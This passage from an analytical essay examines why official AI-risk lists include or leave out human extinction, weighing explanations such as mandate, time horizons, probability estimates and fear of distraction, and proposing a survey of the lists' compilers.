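Differences in mandate are the best-supported explanation, since the same people have written about extinction in one document and left it out of another. Time horizons clearly matter for the Delphi study and probably for lists aimed at current products. Differences in how likely people think extinction is could account for nearly all the variation, but this is inferred from surveys of AI researchers, who did not write most of the lists. The demand for legal proof explains the lack of court cases better than it explains the lists. The House of Lords' warning shows that worry about distraction influences official advice, but the best experiments find little sign of distraction in public opinion, and nobody has measured it in budgets.

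Moral views about future people are the least tested explanation. They would matter most to someone who thinks the chance of extinction is around one in a million, and few published estimates for this century are that low. A fairly simple survey could settle much of this. Researchers could ask the people who compiled each list how likely they think extinction is, and what they would change if they knew the chance was 1%. Those who would then add extinction left it out because they thought it was too unlikely. If others still refused, their reasons would show whether the obstacle was their mandate, the fear of distraction or a moral view.
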